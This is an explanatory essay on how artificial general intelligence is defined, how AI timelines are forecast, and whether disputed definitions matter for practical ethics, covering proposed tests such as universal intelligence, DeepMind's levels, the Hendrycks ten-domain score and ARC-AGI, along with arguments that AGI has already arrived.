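# Uncertain AI timelines, disputed definitions of general intelligence, and whether they matter for practical ethics

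## The terms in use and what a timeline is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the common name for an AI system with broad, roughly human-level ability. The term has no agreed definition, and people who study AI disagree about when such a system will exist and whether one already does. In September 2026, Greg Brockman, the president of the AI company OpenAI, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Three days later, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that nobody has achieved AGI by the stricter test AI researchers use (Roytburg, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, 2026). The AI researcher Gary Marcus complained that Huang "gave no evidence and no definitions" (Business Today, *Nvidia's Jensen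 Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026).

Some governments refer to AGI in their official strategies, and companies organise their plans around it, so a dispute that seems to be only about wording can change what someone has to do. People also disagree about whether the dispute should affect what anyone does.

### Where "AGI" came from

The first known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about how molecular manufacturing and AI might set off an arms race. Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could be used in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations where a human mind would otherwise be needed. They did not have to be conscious or designed like a brain, as long as they could replace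 people in these roles. He argued that during the Cold War, people limited how fast a country could arm, because they get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse, and that a general substitute for the human brain would remove that limit. He also expected real systems to be only roughly human-like and to develop through "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence", so he doubted that there would be a moment when machines became equal to humans.

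Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who did most to popularize "AGI", had not seen Gubrud's paper when he adopted the term. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel says that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI, and thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel disliked the main alternative, "strong AI", because he thought its opposite, "weak AI", was an insulting name for something like the chess computer Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. He was not wholly happy with "AGI" either, because he thought no real system would ever be totally general, though some could be more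 general than others.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that some researchers wanted a new term because they felt the field had narrowed to single tasks such as games and had lost sight of broadly capable, humanlike machines. They used "AGI" for this old goal, to distinguish it from "narrow AI". Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research at the time, took the term as a put-down. In her view it split the field into people doing meaningful work and people wasting their time, although the supposedly narrow work later helped to advance machine intelligence.

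The meaning of "AGI" has changed since then. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Robots continued to struggle with doorknobs and laundry, and according to Mitchell the common definitions then dropped physical tasks, so that AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later of what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, writes that many people have also come to use "AGI" to mean something superhuman. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (the text-trained systems behind chatbots) were general but barely articulate.

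OpenAI published its definition of AGI in an April 2018 charter, which The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered that month. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that this requires a system both to be capable across many kinds of work and to do that work without a person directing every action. Like Gubrud's definition, OpenAI's uses the replacement of human labour as its standard.

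The definition leaves several terms open. "Most" work could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages, and "humans" could mean the average worker or the best one. The definition will also be met later if work includes plumbing and nursing than if it includes only desk work. Fortune (2026) paraphrased it as a system that performs *all* economically valuable work as well as or better than humans, which is harder to meet in one respect ("all" for "most") and easier in another ("as well as" for "outperform"). OpenAI now relies on the definition less. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, restated the company's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity but did not define the term. A few days before Astra's release, he reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

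### Terms with other yardsticks

AGI is one of many terms for advanced AI. The literature review *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* covers 101 definitions of 69 such terms, and sorts them by whether they describe the system's form, the route to building it, its effects on society or some dangerous capability. Four terms matter most for the debate about when advanced AI might arrive.

**High-level machine intelligence (HLMI)** is a term from surveys of AI researchers. Machines reach it when, unaided, they can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system that could do everything except nursing would fall short, as would one that matched a radiologist at ten times the price. The definition doesn't require adoption, so HLMI could exist for years before employers made much use of it.

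**Transformative AI** is defined by its effects. It usually means AI that brings about a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, whether or not the AI resembles a human mind. Interest rates can therefore provide evidence about when investors expect it, which they could not do for HLMI. Halperin co-wrote a 2023 analysis arguing that investors in financial markets do not expect transformative AI for decades. His rule of thumb, which Roytburg reports, is that each percentage point of extra economic growth should add roughly a percentage point to real interest rates, so investors who expected explosive growth would already have pushed those rates up.

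Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term **powerful AI** to "AGI", which he finds imprecise. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote worker does, and can carry out by itself tasks that take people days or weeks. He imagined millions of copies running at once, each working faster than a person. His definition relies mainly on skill level, which he sets at the top of the human range. It doesn't require a body, though the system could operate robots or laboratory equipment through a computer.

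**Superintelligence**, also defined by skill level, is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive fields. The researchers who first adopted the term "AGI" expected AGI to lead to superintelligence because they saw no reason for progress to stop at the human level, which Goertzel described to Musser as "an arbitrary point."

The same system can meet some of these definitions and not others. Suppose a laboratory builds a system that outdoes the best scientists at everything they do on a computer, while no robot can yet change a hospital bed. Amodei could call it powerful AI. It is not HLMI, because HLMI covers every task, including physical ones like changing a bed. It may become transformative, but that could take more than thirty years if factories and clinical trials hold up its discoveries for that long. Whether it is AGI under OpenAI's charter depends on how much of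 the economy's valuable work is done on a computer. People who use different terms could therefore disagree about whether advanced AI has arrived, even if they agree on all the facts about the system.

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* recommends starting from the purpose of a definition rather than looking for the best one. A researcher who wants to build advanced AI needs a description of the technical goal, a social scientist needs to pick out what is affecting society, and a regulator needs a category that a law can use. The review cites work by Krafft and colleagues, who found that AI researchers more often favour definitions based on technical function, while definitions based on human-like performance are more common among policymakers.

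### What a timeline is

In this field, a *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date T at which a stated milestone is reached. It gives the probability P(T ≤ t) that the milestone is reached by the end of each year t. People usually quote one year from it, as in "AGI by 2034", and that year is usually the median, the first year for which this probability is at least one half. If a forecaster thinks there is only a 40% chance that the milestone will ever be reached, their timeline has no median.

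Two hypothetical forecasters, Anna and Ben, have agreed on a milestone: a system that can do any desk job as well as a typical person who holds that job. They give the following probabilities for its arrival.

| By the end of | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 1% |
| 2034 | 50% | 50% |
| 2040 | 60% | 95% |
| 2060 | 90% | 99% |

Anna and Ben both have a median of 2034 for the milestone, but their spreads are very different. Ben is fairly sure it will come within a few years of 2034, while Anna thinks it could come almost at once or a generation later. A newspaper that reported only the medians would miss this difference. A regulator who wants safeguards in place beforehand should worry less about the shared median than about Anna's probability for 2028, which is ten times Ben's.

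Spread also affects how much a forecast changes as time passes. Suppose 2028 ends and the predicted event has not happened. Anna has to drop the 10% she had put on the years up to then and rescale the rest, so her probability for 2034 falls from 50% to (50 − 10)/90, or about 44%, and her median moves to roughly 2037. Ben's figure barely changes. Anna made no mistake and learned only that the event did not happen early. A forecaster whose median keeps moving later may have been wrong all along, but the shift alone does not prove it.

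Then there is the *condition*. Forecasts often come with an assumption attached, and surveys of AI researchers have asked respondents to assume that science carries on without major disruption. Say Anna's figures assume that no war or ban halts AI research. She thinks there is one chance in six of such a halt, and that it would put the milestone off until after 2060. For any year up to 2060, her overall probability is then

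P(T ≤ t) = P(no halt) × P(T ≤ t | no halt).

For 2034 that gives 5/6 × 50%, or about 42%, and she does not reach 50% until 2040. So Anna can truthfully give either 2034 or 2040 as her forecast. Anyone comparing it with somebody else's needs to know which milestone and condition each forecast uses.

Commitments sometimes depend on statements of this kind. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with the right values that comes close to building AGI first. It suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger, which means the median date for the rival's success must fall within two years. Applying this condition requires agreement on what counts as success and whose probabilities to use.

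### Three questions for practical ethics

*Practical ethics* is the study of what people and institutions ought to do in particular cases, such as whether a hospital should rely on a diagnostic model that its doctors cannot inspect, or whether a company should release a model that can write working cyberattacks. Anyone who brings AGI into such a discussion risks treating three separate questions as one.

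- **When will a system with certain abilities arrive?** This is a forecast, and evidence bears on it.
- **What should people call it?** This is a choice of words. Brockman and Marcus could accept every test result for Astra and still disagree about whether it is AGI.
- **What should people do meanwhile?** No forecast or definition settles this alone, because the answer also depends on what matters, who bears the risk and who gets a say.

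How much a practical decision depends on AI timelines or on the definition of general intelligence varies from case to case. A hospital should check its diagnostic model whatever anyone expects of AI in 2034. A government that needs five years to recruit and train inspectors needs a forecast, but the forecast doesn't have to use the term "AGI". A company that has signed a contract containing the term needs to know what it means.

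These disagreements lead to different views on what to do meanwhile. Some people want a measurable definition first, because they think nobody can plan around a milestone, or hold a company to it, without a test for it. Others say general intelligence has already arrived, so ethics and policy should treat it as a present fact. A third view is that AGI is not a milestone, because nobody's obligations change on the day a system qualifies as AGI. Some critics object to the term itself because they think it steers research and moral attention towards the wrong things. Still others think a vague milestone and a broad forecast are enough to plan by, much as people insure a house without knowing whether or when it will burn.

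## The view that general intelligence needs a measurable definition

When Huang announced that AGI had arrived, he did not define AGI, so nobody could check whether he was right. Marcus called the announcement "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, a blog post from the research and advisory firm Forrester. Some researchers expect disputes like this to continue until the field has a test for AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that without a test, people underestimate or overhype current systems and policymakers struggle to write good rules. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds that people change the criteria whenever a specialised system masters something thought to require human intelligence, such as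 mathematics or art.

Forecasts have the same problem. A common way to grade them is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Anna gave a 10% chance that a system able to do any desk job would exist by the end of 2028, and Ben gave 1%. If no such system exists by then, Anna scores 0.01 and Ben 0.0001. If one does, Anna scores 0.81 and Ben 0.98. Somebody has to decide whether the system exists before grading either forecast, so nobody can grade them if Huang says it does and Marcus says it does not.

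A test also has to fix what counts as achievement, and researchers have proposed very different answers.

### Reward across all environments

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "AGI" to Goertzel, later worked with Marcus Hutter on a mathematical definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

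Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent. It is a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment. It is a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of what the agent will see next and how much reward it will get.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
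- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment in the sum. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment has a weight of about one in a million.
- Υ(π), written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

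One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, and the coins and payouts are the environment. With fair coins the best guess is always one head. If the coins are heavily biased, a more intelligent player will notice after some rounds and change the guess. (To keep the total reward below 1, the payouts would have to shrink as the game goes on.)

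Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think intelligence includes preferring simple explanations. For example, someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 on an IQ test should answer 10, even though a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

The weights also give higher scores to agents that do well in many environments. The chess computer Deep Blue would collect almost all the available reward in chess but very little elsewhere, and chess is complex enough to have a tiny weight. Legg and Hutter therefore rank Deep Blue below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions earned reward after which observations, because that program can exploit simple patterns in many environments. Even a change to the rules of chess would require engineers to modify Deep Blue, though Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player.

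Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because there is no general way to calculate K. Finding a 500-bit program that describes an environment shows that K is at most 500, but showing that K is exactly 500 would require ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs never stop running, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which ones. A program that has run for a year without result might still print the description. The set E is also infinite, so a tester could try only a sample of it. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats the formula as a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly, and proposes an approximation.

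Legg and Hutter knew this and argued that a definition differs from a test. They compared intelligence to randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, but in practice they check for a finite list of regularities. If they defined randomness as passing those checks, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passes them all. On this view, researchers should keep the ideal definition and look for better tests.

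This is a good reason to keep the definition, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether AGI has arrived. Legg and Hutter do not know how a person would score. They suspect people might not do especially well compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the senses. The ranking of agents also depends somewhat on the programming language used to measure program length. They expect this dependence to matter little for highly capable agents, but they had no elegant way to remove it.

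### Percentiles of skilled people

Legg was also among the DeepMind researchers who proposed a scale based on human performance. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, sort systems by performance and generality, the two dimensions that Musser also keeps apart. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give the thresholds for a general system:

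| Level | Performance across most tasks |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | short of Level 2 |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | better than all humans |

The same levels apply to narrow systems. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is a narrow system at the Virtuoso level.

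The comparison is with skilled adults because, as Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?*, employers do not fill most jobs with people picked at random. A typical adult knows no Polish, so a system could translate Polish contracts better than most adults and still be useless to a law firm.

The scale doesn't specify how many tasks count as "most". On a list of 100 desk tasks, a system might outperform 95% of skilled people on 40 tasks, 60% on another 20, and 20% on the remaining 40. It would pass the 50th percentile on 60 tasks, making it Competent if "most" means more than half but only Emerging if "most" means at least 80%. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object that the framework treats generality as all or nothing, and that they propose five levels of breadth instead. Five levels would allow a system that could do half of all desk tasks to be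 classed separately from one that could only play Go and from one that could do everything.

Todd reports that the 2025 update of the DeepMind paper still rated the best systems as Emerging. That rating is older than GPT-6 Astra.

Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris and Legg, have since proposed a way to do the measurement. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, attention, learning and social cognition. Testers would give an AI system many tasks for each faculty, using questions that its developers have never seen and an independent party has checked. A large sample of people would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The testers would then report what share of the people the system outperformed in each faculty.

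The resulting profile has ten entries and no overall score. Burnell and colleagues conclude that a system that falls below the human median on even one faculty has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations. They illustrate the method with hypothetical systems because they think existing tests are inadequate, particularly for metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking), attention, learning and social cognition.

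The new proposal also changes the human comparison group, from the skilled adults used in the Levels to a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. A system that matches the median of this sample at accounting could be far below the median of practising accountants. Both comparisons are reasonable, but they measure different things, so a percentile quoted from DeepMind's work is ambiguous unless the writer names the group.

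### Ten cognitive domains

Hendrycks and colleagues count an AI system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To test for this, they use Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the framework behind most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory by grouping tests whose scores rise and fall together from person to person. It puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

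The test has ten domains worth 10% each, and a score of 100% means AGI. It leaves out physical skills and is not meant to predict how many jobs a system could automate. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can check by hand whether a system can do them.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
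| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics, from arithmetic to calculus, and zero for storing new information long term. It scored 7 for reasoning, with full marks for deduction and planning but zero for adaptation, which means working out a hidden sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong" after each attempt. For speed, it was fast at reading, writing and arithmetic but scored zero on reaction time.

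These results are for models from 2023 and 2025, and OpenAI has released stronger ones since. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still takes its machine scores from the same table.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose to weight the domains equally because they wanted to give priority to breadth. But each domain divides further into parts, and some very different abilities count equally. Planning and moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately are each worth one percentage point of the total. A company that cares about planning could reasonably give it a much larger share, and its systems would then get different totals from the same test results.

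A more basic doubt is whether tests that measure an ability in people measure the same ability in machines. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that when psychologists speak of general intelligence, they mean that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, which is different from having many abilities. He analysed language models' benchmark scores as if they were people's test results. Among 19 models with results on all five benchmarks in his core set, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with 40–60% in typical human data. Krakauer is cautious about this apparently strong evidence of general intelligence in the psychologists' sense, because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything and developers train them on overlapping data. Their scores would therefore rise together even if no common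 ability lay behind them.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that researchers have to check separately that a human test still measures the same thing when a machine takes it. It cites work in which language models ranked differently by their scores on human psychological tests than by their actual behaviour. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions. This objection is weaker against an arithmetic test than against a questionnaire about attitudes, because a system that reliably gets sums right can do arithmetic, however it works. It matters more for claims about an underlying capacity such as reasoning, which are the claims that make a score of 57% interesting.

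### Whether strengths can make up for gaps

Adding up ten domain scores amounts to taking their ordinary average. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that this lets strong domains hide a complete failure in another. He proposes a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p. Each one raises the scores to the power p, takes the ordinary average of the results, and raises that to the power 1/p. With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together.

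GPT-5's scores, as percentages, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their ordinary average is 57. For p = 0.5, the square roots of the scores add up to about 70.05. Dividing by ten gives 7.005, and squaring that gives about 49. The geometric mean is zero because the memory storage score is zero.

Fourati also considers an imaginary successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage but is otherwise identical. The different averages give the following results.

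| Average | GPT-5 | Imaginary successor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (p = 1) | 57% | 60% |
| Power mean (p = 0.5) | 49% | 57% |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 0% | 54% |

The same improvement counts as 3, 8 or 54 points, depending on which average is used. A company that wanted to show rapid progress could choose the average that gives 54, and a critic who wanted to show little progress could choose the one that gives 3.

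Fourati's table gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, not 0. (It also has 58% and 50% where the published domain scores give 57% and 49%.) Because a single zero would make the whole mean zero, he replaces zeros with 10^(−6), which he describes as the smallest competence that a test could detect. His result matches a floor of one millionth of full marks, which gives about 15% with the published domain scores. A floor of one thousandth would give about 31%, and a floor of one trillionth about 4%. GPT-5's answers are the same in each case, so the figure mostly reflects the choice of floor. Someone who wants a geometric mean should either accept the zero or use a test that can distinguish degrees of very poor memory.

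Fourati averages the results over all exponents p from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. This average still penalizes gaps heavily. If a score of zero counts as exactly zero, the result is zero for every exponent from −1 to 0, which is half the range. A system with perfect scores in nine domains and a zero in the tenth would score 90% under Hendrycks and colleagues' method and about 36% under Fourati's.

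Fourati's main argument for severity is that abilities depend on one another. People with limited working memory also reason less well, and a complex machine can often do no more than its weakest part allows. However, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics with no long-term storage, so not all the dependencies found in people apply to AI. He also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to the scores of about 10% and 18% that versions of GPT-5 got on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. This is weak support, since the 24% and the ARC-AGI-2 scores measure different things and need not match.

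Whether a system's strengths can make up for its gaps depends on what it is for. A tourist who needs a menu translated is not harmed if the translator forgets her afterwards, but a doctor's assistant that forgets every patient between visits is dangerous, however much medicine it knows. An average combines such cases into one number. Testing cannot show which exponent to use in that average, because choosing one means judging how much the gaps matter.

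The choice of average does not affect what counts as reaching AGI on this definition. No domain score can exceed 100%, so the ordinary average reaches 100% only when every domain does, and then the other averages reach 100% too. Fourati therefore accepts the same threshold for AGI as Hendrycks's group but disagrees about how far GPT-5 was from it. The dispute affects forecasts of when a system will reach 80%, but not forecasts of when one will reach 100%.

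### How quickly a system learns

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, thinks scores like these measure the wrong thing. In Krakauer's summary, Chollet argued in 2019 that doing well on a benchmark shows skill, which developers can produce with enough training data. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much experience it needed.

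Suppose two programs play chess equally well, but one learned from fifty games and the other from fifty million. A tournament would rank them equally, while Chollet would call the first far more intelligent, provided its designers had not built chess knowledge into it. Legg and Hutter similarly ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The adult would easily score higher on the measure proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, but the child might do better on Chollet's definition, because children learn a great deal from little experience.

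Efficiency is hard to measure directly because outsiders rarely know everything that went into training a commercial model. The ARC-AGI tests try to avoid this problem by using tasks that are new to the system, so that it cannot rely on answers it has already learned. In the earlier versions, the test-taker sees a few solved puzzles made of coloured grids and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 uses interactive games in which the player has to discover the goal and how to reach it by trial and error.

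ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* says the games all involve novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, thinks real work makes the same demands. It records every game and the model's written reasoning, which helps it find out why a model failed. For GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, its staff wrote out a working strategy for each public game and used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with it. Two models might get the same score even though one never worked out what the game was about and the other understood it but planned badly.

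Once a test is public, developers can train on similar games, which makes a high score weaker evidence of how well the system learns unfamiliar things. Partly for this reason, Burnell and colleagues want testers to keep their questions private. They also note that a model's apparent intelligence depends on the software around it, such as tools for searching the web or keeping notes. They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give the people in the human sample the same tools. If a system keeps notes in a file and consults them a month later, they would judge whether it can retrieve the information, not whether its memory works like a brain's. ARC-AGI-3 raises the same issue, and GPT-6 Astra's results on it have become part of the argument over whether AGI has arrived.

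### Whether "human-level" means anything

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" cannot define anything because it is not a fixed standard. People differ in ability, culture, schooling and the tools they have. Nobody has settled which tasks count, how to combine them, or how much time and computing power a machine may use. Majumdar adds that even an agreed human baseline would not represent generality, since people are good at what their surroundings have prepared them for and fail at tasks that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic.

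The system that translates Polish contracts might do better than a typical adult, and better than a professional translator with ten minutes, but worse than the same translator with a day. Whether it "translates at human level" depends on which person it is compared with and how much time that person has.

Majumdar concludes that any claim about AGI has to specify a set of tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score them, and what resources the system may use. Changing even one of these slightly can change whether a system qualifies as AGI. Suppose a system must succeed at 90% of office tasks to qualify, and it can do everything except read handwriting. It would qualify in an office where 9% of the tasks involve reading handwriting, but not in one where 11% do.

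He also proves that no computer program could correctly classify every possible system as AGI or not. Tests can still be informative, though. The proof draws on a theorem that covers almost any interesting fact about what programs do, including whether they contain certain bugs, and engineers still learn a lot about software by running it.

People who want a measurable definition can accept most of this and reply that a stated convention is enough. Horses differ in strength, but engineers could compare engines once they fixed one horsepower at 550 foot-pounds per second. Majumdar's conclusion supports this reply, since he holds that claims about AGI are undefined only when nobody has specified the tasks, scoring and resources. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues highly for naming a precise comparison group, the well-educated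 adult, but finds that it fails to state whether a system may wait for a person to prompt it at each step.

The reply works for checking claims and scoring forecasts. If Huang had claimed that Astra scores 100% on Hendrycks's test, somebody could check by running the test. But a clear convention can still be a poor fit for a particular purpose. The sample general knowledge questions include ones about the US civil rights movement and the name of the American president, and the writing tests cover English spelling and punctuation. The well-educated adult in this definition went to school in English, probably in the United States. A forecaster only needs a fixed standard, so this hardly affects forecasts, but it makes the test less useful to a ministry in Jakarta that wants to know whether a system could help its staff.

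People also have to keep to the convention after they have agreed on it. Forrester complains that after Astra's release, Marcus, who co-wrote the Hendrycks definition, moved the argument to ten requirements from a bet he had made. Forrester thinks several of them describe superintelligence, not AGI. Marcus is free to think the ten requirements are a better standard, but a forecaster who had predicted the date of a 100% score would still want to be graded on that score, and someone who had signed a contract that used the definition would also want the original test.

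## The view that general intelligence has already arrived

Some researchers think people can recognise general intelligence in a machine without first agreeing on a test for it. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a commentary in Nature, argues that current large language models have general intelligence, and that people would accept this if they judged machines by the standard they apply to each other.

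Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had already made this claim in 2023, in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared language models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was far slower and less reliable than a modern computer, but people now call it the first general-purpose electronic computer because users could program it for many kinds of calculation. By this comparison, a language model can be general and still be bad at many things.

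### Judging machines as people judge each other

Chen and colleagues informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and they assume that humans have it. They think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, because general intelligence comes in degrees of breadth (how many kinds of task a system can do) and depth (how well it does them). But people can recognise clear cases without a threshold, such as a human, who has general intelligence, or a pocket calculator, which does not.

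The main step in Chen and colleagues' argument is that people should judge understanding in machines the way they judge it in each other. People infer that a colleague understands accounting from what she says and the problems she solves, without looking inside her head, and no single test settles the matter. Chen and colleagues say that language models have already provided more evidence than people usually ask of each other.

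Erika Johnson, who described the commentary for the University of California, says it sorts this evidence into three levels. The Turing-test level covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. Researchers at the university's San Diego campus found in March 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they identified the real people as human. The expert level covers gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think the best models have reached the expert level. They do not count failure at the superhuman level against a model, since very few humans reach it either.

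They also say that general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every subject. A physicist who cannot read a balance sheet still has it. Nor does a system have to work like a human brain or outdo humans, since outdoing humans would be superintelligence. According to Johnson, they complain that industry leaders demand perfect reliability or instant learning, which nobody expects of a person, because these make a product profitable.

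The commentary answers ten objections. Philosophers debated several of the answers in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

One objection is that language models do not set their own goals. Chen and colleagues agree that even the models that write and fix software usually start only when a user gives them a task. But they argue that an oracle that gave accurate answers whenever asked would be intelligent, even if it never started anything itself. Will Conner answers that *general* intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in a new situation and adapting to pursue them. The oracle example doesn't refute him, since someone could call the oracle intelligent and still deny that its intelligence is general.

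Another objection is that models have no bodies. Chen and colleagues reply that people would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. They think demanding a body shows a bias towards humans. Daniel Story points out that their own definition is based on what humans can do, and that some human cognitive tasks involve controlling a body. Chen and colleagues could leave those tasks out, as Hendrycks and colleagues do in their test, but then whether a model counts as general depends partly on the choice of tasks.

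Critics also say that children learn a concept from a few examples, while a language model needs enormous amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess player who took ten years to become a master plays as well as one who took a year. They judge the skill a system ends up with, while Chollet judges how efficiently it learned. The two sides could therefore agree on how much text a model needed and still disagree about whether it is intelligent.

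### Whether behaviour is enough

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour, arguing that intelligent behaviour cannot be the same thing as intelligence. In the Daily Nous discussion, he imagines a gigantic table that lists a suitable reply to every possible typed message. A machine that looked up its replies in this table could do any task that people can set through a keyboard, but only the people who wrote the table would be intelligent, not the machine.

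Nobody could build such a table. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^200 possible 50-word messages, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Even if only one in 10^100 of these messages made sense, the table would still be far too big. Maudlin accepts this but says it doesn't matter, because his point is about what "intelligence" means. That is a good reply to anyone who defines intelligence as behaviour, but Chen and colleagues use behaviour as evidence of intelligence, and the strength of that evidence depends on which other explanations are physically possible. A system that answers thousands of new questions well cannot be using a table like Maudlin's.

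Maudlin also argues that conversation is weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine than in a person. Shoppers can usually tell at a glance that an apple in a grocery store grew on a tree, but a glance would no longer be enough if they learned that many people had been making convincing fake apples. Similarly, he thinks, we can infer intelligence from a person's conversation because we know that she has a human brain and grew up among people, while engineers built language models to produce human-sounding text. This is a reason to require more evidence from a machine than from a person, but it doesn't establish how much more. Maudlin says that output alone would never convince him.

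Vannacci (2026) makes a related objection in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature. He says that Chen and colleagues treat humans and language models as two black boxes, to be judged only by their outputs, and he calls this symmetry "fictitious". We do not fully understand how human minds work, and our concept of intelligence comes from them. But engineers designed language models and know their operating principle, which is to predict the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks this principle is enough to explain what the models do, so we need not suppose that they understand anything. To establish AGI, he argues, someone would have to show that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour.

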